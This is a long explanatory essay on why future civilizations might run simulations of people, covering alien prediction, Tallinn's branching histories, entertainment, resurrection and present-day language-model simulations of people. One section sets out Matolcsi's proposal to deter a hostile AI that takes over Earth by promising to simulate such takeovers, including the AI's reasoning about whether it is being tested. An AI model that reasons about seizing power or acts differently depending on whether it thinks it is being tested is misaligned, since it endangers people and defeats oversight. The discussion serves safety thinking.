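The superintelligence could instead estimate how often civilizations end up peaceful or aggressive, how often an AI system displaces its makers, and what goals those AI systems have. The answers depend on the civilizations' origins. A species descended from solitary hunters might build different institutions, and different AI, from one descended from herd animals. Within a single species, the AI's goals might depend on which group built it first and how careful that group was. The superintelligence could simulate many species with different origins and count the results. If 1,500 of 10,000 simulated species produced civilizations that keep bargains and 500 produced civilizations that break them, it would estimate a three in four chance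 that a neighbouring civilization would keep a bargain.

Turchin and colleagues describe a simpler version of this, in which an alien civilization sees no others and wants to know why. They suggest that it could simulate many possible civilizations to estimate how civilizations are distributed in the universe. They call this a "Fermi simulation", after the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. The civilization could then use the same simulations to estimate what its neighbours want.

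Some writers think superintelligences would also cooperate with civilizations they can never contact. In "acausal trade", each party does something the other values because it predicts the other will reciprocate. A civilization that loves forests might set aside a few planets for music if it expects music lovers beyond its reach to plant forests in return. They can't exchange messages, so the trade depends on how well each predicts the other. Matolcsi thinks reliable predictions might require simulations.

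The motive is much weaker for a civilization that expects no neighbours within reach and sees no sense in acausal trade. Such trade depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and many decision theorists would reject it because a civilization's actions do not cause others beyond its reach to do anything in return.

### Why the simulations would cluster around the arrival of AI

The programmer Jaan Tallinn, who helped launch Skype, proposed that superintelligences would simulate one another to talk. In *Why Now?*, Tallinn (2012) explains that light is very slow for a fast-thinking mind, and that travelling in search of company wastes energy. But a superintelligence results from a physical computation, so another one could run the same computation at home. If each interacted with an accurate simulation of the other, this could be indistinguishable from a conversation between them.

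In Tallinn's scenario, a superintelligence would look for partners worth talking to by simulating how possible minds might arise. Many of these minds would share a past, and computing that past more than once would be wasteful. The superintelligence would therefore run one history up to the creation of a simulated superintelligence, back up one step and run a slightly different ending, then back up two steps, and so on. The histories would form a tree, with the most branches just before the simulated superintelligences appear.

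Suppose the simulator wants 1,024 variants of a 10,000-year history. If it ran each one separately, it would have to simulate about 10 million years. If it ran the first 9,900 years once, then doubled the number of branches at the start of each of the last ten decades, it would have to simulate only about 30,000 years. About two-thirds of this simulated time would fall in the final century, including about a third of the total in the final decade.

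Tallinn stresses that this is only a hypothesis to explain why we find ourselves so close to what may be the most important event in history. The result depends on where the tree branches. If biology largely determines what a civilization ends up wanting, the simulator has to vary evolution, which spreads the branches over a much longer period. If the simulator doubles the number of branches every day instead of every decade, the last ten days account for 99.9 percent of the time simulated after branching begins. The transition to AI gets decades of coverage only if differences that arise over decades affect the outcome.

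Tallinn's version also has a problem that estimating a civilization's values avoids. If two superintelligences each run an exact simulation of the other, each simulation must contain a simulation of the simulator, and so on without end. Even without this problem, a simulator that wants to converse with a mature superintelligence might use far more computation on that mind than on the people who preceded it. A simulator that only wants to know a civilization's values can stop once the new AI's goals have settled, while the AI is still small, so it has more reason to concentrate on the years in which a species builds AI. Turchin and colleagues also expect simulations of how the first general AI arose to be among the most common kinds.

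Not all of these simulations would be ancestor simulations. A search through alien biology might produce very few people like us. But a superintelligence that humans built would have detailed records of how only one civilization arose, so variations on human history would be a natural place to start.

### A promise to simulate AI takeovers

A related proposal uses simulations to influence an AI rather than to predict it. Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who suggested it on an internet message board in 2007 as a way to deter a rogue AI. In Matolcsi's version, humanity promises to simulate many societies that are about to build AI, if it builds a superintelligence that shares its aims and settles much of the universe. In these simulations, an AI with other goals takes over. If it spares the simulated humans and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators give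 it ten planets in the real universe. It must make this change before it becomes intelligent enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. If it refuses, it can expect at most a server to run on.

An AI that really does take over the Earth would not know whether it was in one of these tests. If it cares only about paperclips, sparing humanity costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if the world is simulated. If q is the probability that it is in a test, sparing humanity is the better choice when:

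10 × q > 1 × (1 − q), or q > 1/11

So a probability of just over 9 percent would be enough. The promise could produce that probability even if humanity rarely succeeds. If humanity succeeds in one world in 1,000 and then runs a million tests there, there are about 1,000 simulated takeovers for every real one.

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whose objections Matolcsi quotes, sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans, since they might want something else. Matolcsi replies that an AI would consider who is likely to simulate Earth just before superintelligence arrives, and that humanity's descendants have at least as good a reason as anyone. He concedes that the argument fails if there are too many other plausible simulators. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI would find it and take it as evidence of what humanity's descendants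 would do. Turchin (2021) also writes directly to a possibly hostile AI in *Message to Any Future AI*, to persuade it that exterminating humanity is not in its interest.

Soares also doubts that the survivors could offer enough. If success took 75 lucky coin tosses, the odds would be about 1 in 4 × 10^22, and all the matter the survivors controlled would hardly secure a single star for the losers. Matolcsi replies that the relevant odds are the chance that civilizations broadly like ours succeed, rather than the chance that our own world succeeds from its present position, and that the odds for such civilizations are unlikely to be so small.

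Soares also objects that the survivors would not know what the AI systems in the failed worlds wanted, since some might want paperclips and others giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggests that they could find out by simulating the creation of such systems and sampling the values that result. Suppose humans succeed in half of all worlds, and 100 kinds of AI are equally likely to take over in the rest. The survivors divide ten planets equally among the 100 goals. A paperclip-maker then gives up one planet in the 0.5 percent of worlds it controls, an average loss of 0.005 planets, and receives a tenth of a planet in the 50 percent where humans succeed, an average gain of 0.05. The gain is ten times the loss however many kinds of AI there are, because a larger number reduces both in the same proportion.

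The proposal's greatest weakness as a reason to expect simulations is that the simulators would gain nothing by keeping the promise, since they would already have survived by the time they could run the tests. One commenter on Matolcsi's post compares the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult probably would keep such a vow if it cost only a hundred-millionth of the fortune, and that he means to keep his own. He also thinks that a few people who remember the danger could fund the whole scheme. If even one such group were free to run simulations with conscious people, its civilization would count as interested.

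Another commenter points out that an AI that wins could also simulate its own early days, in worlds where a young AI does best by ignoring humans, until the human tests were only a small share of the total. With the earlier figures of one success in 1,000 and a million tests, each victorious AI would need about 100,000 simulations to keep that share down to 1 percent. Whichever side won would then have a reason to simulate the transition to AI. But the commenter doubts that this contest would happen, since an AI that reasons well would consider only how likely each side was to win and how large a reward it would get. Its own simulations would also come too late to change what it had already done.

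### How much simulation prediction requires

None of these purposes obviously requires a world full of conscious people. To learn which goals an AI ends up with, a simulator might model the engineers who build it in detail and everyone else statistically. This is harder if the AI learns from the writings and behaviour of billions of people, but even then the simulator needs only realistic versions of that data, which it might be able to produce without simulating every person.

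Matolcsi would prefer his tests to contain no conscious humans. He suggests using unconscious figures or willing actors from outside the simulation, and would create conscious people only if the AI could otherwise tell that it was in a test. In that case he would give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed. An AI cannot easily check whether the humans around it are conscious, so unconscious figures might be enough. A paperclip-maker would have no such scruples, and would presumably use whichever method predicted most accurately with the least computation.

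*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* makes a similar point about strategic intelligence. It accepts that a civilization might want complex simulations for this purpose, but sees no obvious reason why simulations that need less computation, with shorter histories or no conscious beings, would not work as well. Shorter histories would not greatly reduce the number of simulated people, because Tallinn's tree already saves computation by simulating the shared past only once and still has many simulated people in the final century. But if models without consciousness predicted equally well, prediction would no longer be a motive for running ancestor simulations.

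The number of runs matters too. With 1,000 independent runs, the typical error in the estimated share of civilizations that keep bargains is at most 1.6 percentage points, which may be good enough for most decisions. If each branch has nine billion people, the last century of the tree with 1,024 endings contains as much human life as about 37 complete histories. If f_P is 0.1, more than a quarter of mature civilizations would have to run one such tree for most human life to be simulated. With a tree that doubles every five years over the same century, and so has about a million endings, the threshold would fall to about one in 1,900.

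A superintelligence might want that many because the stakes are so high. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates that a year's delay in settling the cosmos puts three galaxies out of reach, about one part in five billion of the reachable total. A decision that improved the outcome by only one part in a billion would therefore gain about 15 galaxies, far more than the resources needed to simulate a few million histories. As with the study of 1914, though, more runs would not correct a flawed model, and the simulator might be unable to check its model against real aliens until it met some.

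## Entertainment, art and commemoration as motives

A superintelligence that simulates people to predict a rival does not need them to be conscious if a simpler model predicts equally well. But for someone who wants to know how it felt to be alive in 2002, or who wants a dead sister back, a conscious human mind is part of the goal.

Entertainment could produce minds like ours in three ways. A visitor might take on a past life and forget their own while living it. Simulators might fill a world with people for a visitor to meet. Or they might create a populated world for others to watch or admire, as people today watch a play. The visitor in the first case is already conscious. In the other two cases, the simulated people would be conscious only if the simulators made them so, and unconscious characters that need less computation might be enough.

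### Visitors who forget their own lives

In *Innocence Lost*, the philosopher Barry Dainton (2002) distinguishes hard simulations from soft ones. A hard simulation acts on a brain so that its neurons produce experiences of a world that isn't there. A soft simulation runs as software, and its inhabitants are conscious only if software can be.

In a hard simulation, implants might feed a visitor's brain the sights and sounds of 2002, detect the movements she intends to make, and temporarily replace her memories with those of someone from that year. Her own neurons would still produce her experience, as they do when she dreams, so hard simulations could exist even if no computer could be conscious. Dainton thinks that even people who believe the mind is immaterial should accept this, since they agree that events in the brain affect what we experience. He also suggests that, instead of using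 implants, the visitor might take a drug that brings on a lifelike dream, and choose its setting beforehand by reading about the period or watching an old soap opera.

Dainton calculates how quickly day trips of this kind could outnumber real days. About six billion people were alive in 2002:

6 billion people × 365 days ≈ 2 × 10^12 days of real experience

Suppose that civilization lasts another 10,000 generations once the technology is common, with ten billion people in each, and that everyone spends one day of their life in a simulated 2002:

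10,000 generations × 10 billion people × 1 day = 10^14 days of simulated experience

That makes fifty simulated days for every real one, so someone who seems to be living in 2002 would have only about a one in fifty chance of really being there. In a longer future, a much smaller share of people would have to travel to produce the same ratio. If there were a million generations of 100 billion people, or 10^17 in all, one in a thousand of them would have to make the trip.

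The ratio is this high because every visitor goes to the same year. The 10^14 days amount to about 270 billion years of experience, roughly a twentieth of the 5 trillion years Bostrom estimates for all of human history. Even if everyone in the longer future visited, their visits would equal only about 55 complete histories. With f_P at 0.1, nearly one in five mature civilizations would have to make visits on that scale for most human life to be simulated.

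The visitors also have to forget who they are. A tourist who keeps her memories knows that she is on a trip, so her experience is not much like that of someone who lives in 2002, and many people might prefer to see the past as themselves. The visitors also need brains, which AI systems lack, so a civilization of AI systems could visit the past only as software unless it built brains for the purpose.

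Strictly speaking, a hard simulation is not an ancestor simulation, because a brain, not a computer, produces the consciousness in it. The second alternative could therefore be true even if most people who seem to be living in 2002 were visitors.

### Worlds made for guests and audiences

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson (2001) notes that people have always loved to pretend and to watch others pretend, and that they keep getting better at it, from storytelling to virtual reality. He therefore expects our descendants to run some historical simulations for research, but "perhaps the vast majority" for stories and entertainment. He concedes that the mixture will differ from today's in ways nobody can anticipate.

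In his example, someone asks to play a famous film actor at a party at the turn of the millennium. The simulation might last one night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from it. If the player left to wander the city, the program could erase the people at the party and create new ones in the street. The simulation might also end early if the player got bored.

A simulated six-hour party with 200 conscious people contains only 50 days of human life. To produce as much human life as one complete history, ten billion people would each have to run one every evening for ten years. If they and their successors each ran one a year for a million years, they would produce about 270 histories' worth, and simulated people would be the majority if more than about one mature civilization in 27 did the same. Hanson could therefore be right that most simulations would be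 entertainment, even if research on whole societies accounted for most of the simulated people.

A world created as a work of art could be much larger. One complete history would contain as much human life as about 36 trillion of these parties. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992) imagines a universe full of vast, bodiless minds to whom human concerns are as remote as those of bacteria are to us. But just as people occasionally think about a particular bacterium, one of these minds might occasionally recall a human event so vividly that the people in it lived again. The recollection might be accurate or "artistically enhanced", depending on its purpose.

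Moravec concludes that even if such minds spent only an infinitesimal fraction of their energy on the human past, they would replay all of history many times. He estimates that the matter of one solar system could store 10^30 cities of a million people each. At that density, everyone who has ever lived would fit into one part in 10^25 of the solar system. Recreating our history would therefore require very little interest in us, but Moravec has to assume that these minds would have that interest. He also assumes that they would recall us in enough detail to make us conscious. They might not, just as a person can think about a bacterium without reconstructing it molecule by molecule.

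### Who would pay for a simulation

Katsamakas (2023), in *Business models for the simulation hypothesis*, argues that a civilization will want to use its resources productively for as long as it seeks to grow. Even a wealthy individual would then need some economic reason to run a simulated world. He describes three arrangements:

- An organization could run the world as a project of its own, for example as a museum exhibit or to produce data for research.
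- A company could sell access to it as a service, for a single fee or a subscription. Clients would not have to build worlds of their own.
- A company could turn it into a platform, where other businesses add content and the owner charges them, the users or both.

A service of this kind could raise the interested fraction, because people who don't own a planet-sized computer could use it too. A rare interest in simulated history would then be more likely to lead to a simulation.

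Katsamakas concludes that the second alternative is probably false if a viable business model exists. He explains how a company could charge for a simulated world, but he does not show that its customers would want the inhabitants to be conscious. The company would save most of the computing cost if unconscious characters satisfied them. People also spend money on hobbies that earn them nothing, so some might run simulations even without a business model.

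He also suggests that running a simulation for fifteen billion years would be a poor use of time, which might be evidence that we don't live in one. This argument assumes that time passes at the same rate inside and outside the simulation. Simulators could run history far faster than it happened, and could leave out the billions of years before people existed.

### Bringing back the dead

*The Appeal Mechanism, Ethical Dilemma and Value Guidance of AI Resurrection* (2026) describes programs that already imitate a dead person's appearance and voice and let the living interact with the imitation. It lists emotional connection and the preservation of memory among the needs these programs meet. Nairn and Bhargava, in *The Datafication of the Soul*, observe that the afterlife is becoming a technological and commercial question as well as a religious one. Chatbots of dead relatives show that people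 want the dead back, but that some mourners will accept much less than a conscious copy.

Another motive is to bring back the dead themselves. In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin proposes that a future AI could do this by simulating the past. It would first collect every surviving trace of human history, including writings, videos, DNA from graves and the memories of the living. Then it would run history forward from known conditions and steer it towards known results, so that Homer, for example, writes the *Iliad*. The AI would save each person's mind at the moment of death and move it to a simulated afterlife, which might at first match that person's religious expectations. To limit suffering, it would skip the most unbearable moments and add only their effects on the person.

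Turchin argues that it makes more sense to simulate everyone than to revive one person at a time. A realistic simulation of one life already includes hundreds or thousands of other people, and the work of simulating them is mostly wasted if nobody intends to revive them. A complete simulation can also use the same piece of evidence to reconstruct many people. The remains of a tower, for instance, are evidence about the memories of everyone who lived in the town.

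One objection is that a civilization could do more good by creating new, happy people than by resurrecting the dead. Turchin replies that society doesn't abandon terminally ill patients to pay for more births, because people have bonds with those who already exist. He also cites the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov, who held that the living owe it to their forebears to resurrect them. A revived person would miss her own parents and have the same duty to them, and they to theirs, until the project included everyone who had ever lived. If this is right, a mature civilization could have a motive to resurrect people whom none of its members had known, as long as someone at the start of the chain still missed the recently dead.

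The physicist Frank Tipler has a more extravagant proposal that does not depend on records. As Dainton reconstructs it, Tipler assumes that a computer can reproduce any conscious life and that the number of possible human lives of finite length is finite. If our descendants acquire effectively unlimited computing power, they can run every possible human life, including the lives of everyone who has died.

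Simulating every possible human life would require unlimited computing power. Moravec estimated that 10^15 bits are enough to encode a human brain. That many bits can be set in 2^(10^15) ways, a number with about 300 trillion digits. Only a tiny proportion of these settings would encode a working human mind, but that would still leave far more possible lives than a planet-sized computer could simulate. Tipler expected the collapse of the universe to supply the necessary energy, but astronomers have since found that the universe's expansion is speeding up.

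Turchin's plan needs far less computation, but it can't recover facts that left no trace, so he proposes filling the gaps at random. If nobody knows whether a dead man's surname was Smith or Simpson, the simulation would use a quantum event to select one. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so the man with the other name is revived in another branch. Each civilization would in effect revive the dead of other branches and trust the civilizations there to revive its own, a form of acausal trade. If there are no other branches, the mourners get someone who fits everything they remember but may not be the person who died.

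Simulating history to revive the dead would produce few simulations, because a civilization has to revive its dead only once. If a tenth of civilizations reached maturity (f_P = 0.1) and each of those ran one such simulation, there would be one simulated history for every ten real ones, and about 9 percent of people would live in simulations. The share would be much larger if civilizations reran history until it matched the records, instead of filling gaps in the records at random, or if many groups each revived the dead separately. It would be smaller if civilizations had other ways to bring people back. Turchin and Chernyakov, in *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, call cryonics, which preserves the dead at low temperatures, the best-known approach. A civilization that could repair a preserved brain would not need to simulate the life that shaped it.

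### Whether pleasure alone would be enough

Bostrom suggests that mature civilizations might lose interest in simulation as entertainment because they may come to regard recreation as a very inefficient way to get pleasure. They could get the same pleasure with far fewer resources by stimulating the brain's reward centres directly.

The usual reply is that people want more than pleasure. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In his 1989 version, they would enter it for life and forget doing so. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 percent of participants in one study did not want to plug in. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) used a shorter version of the scenario, and 71 percent refused. People who turn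 down a lifetime of wonderful experiences would presumably also turn down a lifetime of bare pleasure.

But the experience machine is a kind of simulation, so people's refusals to plug in could also count against simulated pasts. They are weak evidence about short visits, because Nozick explicitly sets aside whether to try the machine for a while in his 1989 version. Dainton adds that lives in the machine are solitary and follow a script. People may object to having a machine live their lives for them, but this objection doesn't apply to a shared simulated world where everyone makes their own decisions.

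The surveys are also weaker evidence than they appear. In the study where 84 percent refused, about a third of those who refused had ignored some condition of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. De Brigard (2025), in *REALITY DOESN'T MATTER*, attributes refusals partly to risk aversion and status quo bias, the tendency to prefer one's present situation. He supports this with a reversed scenario, in which people learn that their lives are already simulated and can choose to unplug. If people mainly want to keep the life they have, their refusals don't show that they value anything besides pleasure. The same bias could also keep a civilization used to direct stimulation from giving it up.

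We can't infer from surveys of people today what minds with redesigned desires would want. But Bostrom's suggestion supports the second alternative only if nearly everyone with enough computing power stops caring about anything that simulations provide and direct stimulation doesn't. Direct stimulation would use fewer resources, but that is a weak reason to give up simulations when a single planet-sized computer could run about 10^18 of Hanson's parties in a second. The suggestion also fits commemoration poorly, because stimulation might end a mourner's wish to have her sister back but wouldn't fulfill it.

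### Whether anyone would choose lives like ours

If people visited the past for fun, we might expect them to choose exciting lives. Most lives contain a lot of housework and waiting, and some contain years of pain. Dainton accepts that people with especially interesting lives have more reason than others to suspect that their lives are simulated. Hanson similarly expects simulators to favour "pivotal" people and events. A civilization that simulated only film stars and generals would not produce many people with ordinary lives, however many simulations it ran.

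Worlds made for guests and audiences have more room for ordinary lives. A film star needs fans and a general needs soldiers, although the simulators might save computation by making the fans and soldiers shadow people. Audiences also enjoy stories about suffering, and Hanson thinks martyrdom could make a person's story compelling enough for others to want to simulate it. Simulations made to commemorate the dead would include dull lives, since most of the dead led them. A visitor who wanted to know what 2002 was like might also choose an unremarkable day, and could tolerate a dull day more easily than a dull lifetime.

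Dainton anticipates the objection that, thousands of years from now, not even one person in a thousand would bother to find out what it was like to live in 2002. He answers that people who have always known they might be simulated could long for a time when nobody had to worry about it, and that the early twenty-first century might especially attract them as the time when people first became aware of the possibility. This is a guess about the tastes of people in the distant future, and an earlier century might better suit someone who longs for a time before that worry.

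If the future is long enough, simulated visitors to our era could outnumber its real inhabitants even if the era is no more popular than any other. Suppose that each of the 10^17 people in Dainton's longer future spends one simulated day in a randomly chosen year of the last 5,000. Each year would then receive 2 × 10^13 visits, or ten simulated days for every day that someone really lived in 2002. In his shorter future, with 10^14 people, there would be only one simulated day for every hundred real ones, so visitors would have to choose 2002 more than a hundred times as often as the average year to outnumber its real inhabitants.

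## What present simulations of people with language models show

Claims about what people will enjoy thousands of years from now are hard to check. It is easier to find out what people do when simulating others first becomes cheap, because researchers and companies have been doing it since about 2022 with large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Given a description of a person and a question, a model produces an answer that such a person might give.

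Anyone who simulates people with a language model has to decide whom to simulate and in how much detail, and those decisions are some evidence about what a mature civilization would want. These are not ancestor simulations, since most of the people simulated are our contemporaries and few researchers think the simulated versions are conscious.

### How a language-model agent works

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to act the part of a person over time. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known early use of such agents, a simulated town called Smallville with 25 inhabitants. Each inhabitant starts as a paragraph describing a persona. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy and lives with his wife, who is a professor, and his son, who studies music theory. The program splits this paragraph into separate statements and stores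 them as John's first memories.

Whatever John does or perceives then goes into his memory store as a sentence with a time attached. The store soon contains too much for the language model to use at once, so the program retrieves only the memories with the highest scores:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The recency score shrinks by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last retrieved the memory, falling to about 43 percent of its original value after a week. For the importance score, the program has the language model rate each new memory from 1 to 10, with cleaning a room rated 2 and asking someone on a date rated 8. The relevance score measures how similar the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1 before adding them.

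Two or three times a day, when enough important things have happened, the program also prompts the model to draw general conclusions from an agent's recent memories. Park and colleagues call this reflection. Asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a student named Klaus picks Maria, who shares his enthusiasm for research, whereas without reflection he picks a neighbour he often passes in his dormitory. The model also writes a plan for each day and divides it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. If it chose Klaus's actions one at a time, he would eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00, because lunch is plausible at each of those times.

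To test the town, Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, 12 other agents heard about it, and five came at the right time. Of the other seven, three said they were busy and four said they were interested but never planned to go. The agents also made mistakes that people would not. They rarely turned down a suggestion, and one described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Simulating the two days cost thousands of dollars.

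This design does not copy a brain. Between decisions, John Lin is a list of sentences in a file, and the same language model makes decisions for him and every other agent. These agents are far less detailed than the replication that Bostrom relies on for consciousness. They might conceivably be conscious for some other reason, but Park and colleagues compare them to animated Disney characters and deny that they have genuine agency.

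### Simulated voters and customers

A synthetic respondent is a simpler kind of simulation, because it only has to answer a survey. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real participants in American surveys, with details such as race, age, ideology and church attendance. They then had GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, complete a sentence about how that person had voted. The completion matched the participant's vote in 85 percent of cases for the 2012 presidential election, 87 percent for 2016 and 89 percent for 2020, even though the 2020 election took place after the model's training text ended in 2019. The model did badly with independents who leaned towards neither party, matching only 53 percent of their votes in 2020, hardly better than chance.

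In another test, Argyle and colleagues used lists of four words describing each party's supporters, some written by GPT-3 and others by people. Human judges thought people had written 61.2 percent of GPT-3's lists and 61.7 percent of the human lists. Producing GPT-3's lists cost $29.

Companies soon began using language models to simulate customers. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the consulting firm PyMC Labs worked with the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive on a method for testing new products. A language model describes in its own words how a customer might react to a product, and software finds the point on a rating scale that best fits the description. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the method's rankings reached about 90 percent of the consistency that people show when they answer the same questions twice.

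The cost of these simulations has kept falling. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics. Its advantage in predicting the exact spread of answers was smaller. On questions it had not seen, from surveys like those in its training data, about 4.5 percent of its answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 percent if the national result were used for every group.

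### Agents built from interviews

A simulation can reproduce a population's opinions without matching any individual in it. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested agents person by person in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, and an AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours about their life story and views. The participants also took surveys and a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

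The repeat answers matter because people don't always answer the same question the same way. If someone changes her answer to one question in five, even a perfect model of her could not be expected to match all her first answers. In the original version of the study, agents given the interview transcripts predicted participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, 85 percent as accurately as participants reproduced their own. Park and colleagues later repeated the simulations with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the share of survey answers that each method predicted correctly in the later version.

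| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

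With the interview alone, the agents reached 87 percent of people's own consistency (69.4 / 79.5). Giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75 percent, which makes that figure less impressive. Demographic details hardly improved on the 75 percent baseline, even with one of the best models. The interviews did add information about individuals, but a small part of them provided most of the benefit. When the researchers deleted 80 percent of each transcript at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent.

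The agents were worse at predicting what people did with money. In the economic games, none of the agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 did better than guessing that everyone would make the average choice. They tended to choose what would earn the most, while real people were more willing to give money away or to trust a stranger with it. The smaller trained model came somewhat closer to people's choices, but it predicted the same choice for nearly everyone and tended to overestimate their generosity.

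### Where the simulations fail

Simulated people vary too little. In the study by Park and colleagues, answers based on demographic details had only 70 percent of the real spread, and adding interviews and surveys raised this to 87 percent. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an extreme example. A model correctly described the answers to a question as splitting 70/30, but when asked 200 times to give a single answer, it gave the more common one every time. If 300 of a town's 1,000 people would join a protest, a model with this flaw would simulate a town with no protesters.

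The agents also tend towards stereotypes. When the model answered based on a short paragraph participants had written about themselves, its answers were closer to what it would predict from their age, gender, race and politics than to what they had said, by about 16 percentage points. When it had both interviews and survey answers, its answers were closer to what participants had said, but only by 3.6 points.

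The results can depend heavily on how a researcher sets up the simulation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that every such study involves: the model, how random its answers are, how much it is told about each person, and how the researcher samples its answers to the survey's scales. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that, for one European survey, telling the model each respondent's country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from about zero to 0.52. Accuracy remains a problem with newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested two ways of generating respondents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human one.

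For anyone who wants to use simulations to study causes, the most important failure concerns experiments, although the results look good at first sight. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters, and its accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of 78 percent of 276 field experiments from economics, but the predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas.

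But a correlation measures whether larger predictions go with larger effects, and it can be high even when every prediction is far too large. If three treatments shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, predictions of 5, 10 and 15 points have a perfect correlation with the truth. In the five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, the effects among the best-informed agents had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones but were typically about five times too large. Among agents given only demographic details, the effects were about eight times too large.

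Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested three language models on data from a climate-psychology experiment that tried different messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regressions fitted to the human data. But their estimates of how much each message changed people's answers were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions. This was partly because the models linked belief and behaviour too closely. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 among one model's simulated people.

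When Li and Ji gave the models examples of how similar people had answered, the individual predictions improved, but one model's error in estimating effects on action rose from 8 to 44 percentage points. These were small and fairly old models, and newer ones may do better. Still, a simulated population can resemble the real one without responding to changes as real people would. A historian who wants to know what would have happened in 1914 without the assassination needs those responses to be accurate.

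### Larger societies of simpler people

Researchers have also built much larger versions of Smallville. *GenWorld* (2026) simulates 196,608 residents of the Japanese city of Higashihiroshima and assigns them to actual buildings. If 200,000 agents each made a decision every 15 minutes, one simulated day would take 19.2 million requests to a language model. *GenWorld* calls this impractical, and the builders of other large simulated societies avoid it in various ways.

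AgentSociety, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), has more than 10,000 agents who travel, work and shop in a realistic city and are more strictly controlled than those in Smallville. OASIS can have up to a million agents, but not all of them are active at once, and many of their actions do not involve the language model. AgentTorch simulated a COVID-19 epidemic in New York City with a million agents. According to *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), AgentTorch asks the language model for one decision for each demographic type and applies it to every agent of that type. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reaches a billion agents by replacing the full language model with imitations that need less computation.

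Even an agent that makes all its own decisions needs far less computation than a brain. A language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) performs roughly 26 billion operations for each word it reads or writes. An agent that makes 96 decisions a day, each involving 1,000 words, would use about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a day. Bostrom's estimates for a human brain come to between 9 × 10^18 and 9 × 10^21 operations a day, about 3,500 to 3.5 million times as many.

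*SocioVerse2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers pause a simulated society, change something in its environment, and run both versions onwards with the same population. Historians of the First World War would want this feature, which resembles Greene's proposed experiments on 1914 but uses language-model agents in place of fully simulated people. The case studies, however, concern present-day subjects such as segregation in Chicago, consumer confidence and the German car market. An earlier system, SocioVerse 1.0, also aimed to represent a present-day society, and matched its simulated population to census data to do so.

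Interest in simulating people with language models is growing quickly. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 found 4,200 results for that year alone, and argues that standards for checking the simulations have not kept up. Low cost is part of the attraction. *CityReal* (2026) puts the one-time cost of adjusting its agents to a population at about $248, and finds that running 1,000 of them for a day costs much less than a comparable study with people.

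### Models trained on the writing of the past

A few researchers want to simulate people from earlier times. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) examines whether a language model could reproduce the written culture of a past era. An ordinary model can play a diplomat in the spring of 1914, but its training text includes a century of books about the war that followed. The WarAgent simulations of the world wars have this problem. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date does not reliably work.

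The alternative is to train a model only on old texts. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on text that ends in 1913. They tested it on 2,344 historical events to see how much it had learned and whether later knowledge had slipped in. Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, was trained on English-language books, newspapers, patents and court decisions published before 1930. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) takes a similar approach to Classical Chinese, using pre-modern works. It is intended for research on historical language and on how to keep later knowledge out of a model, but some behavioural scientists hope to use period models in studies as substitutes for people who died long ago.

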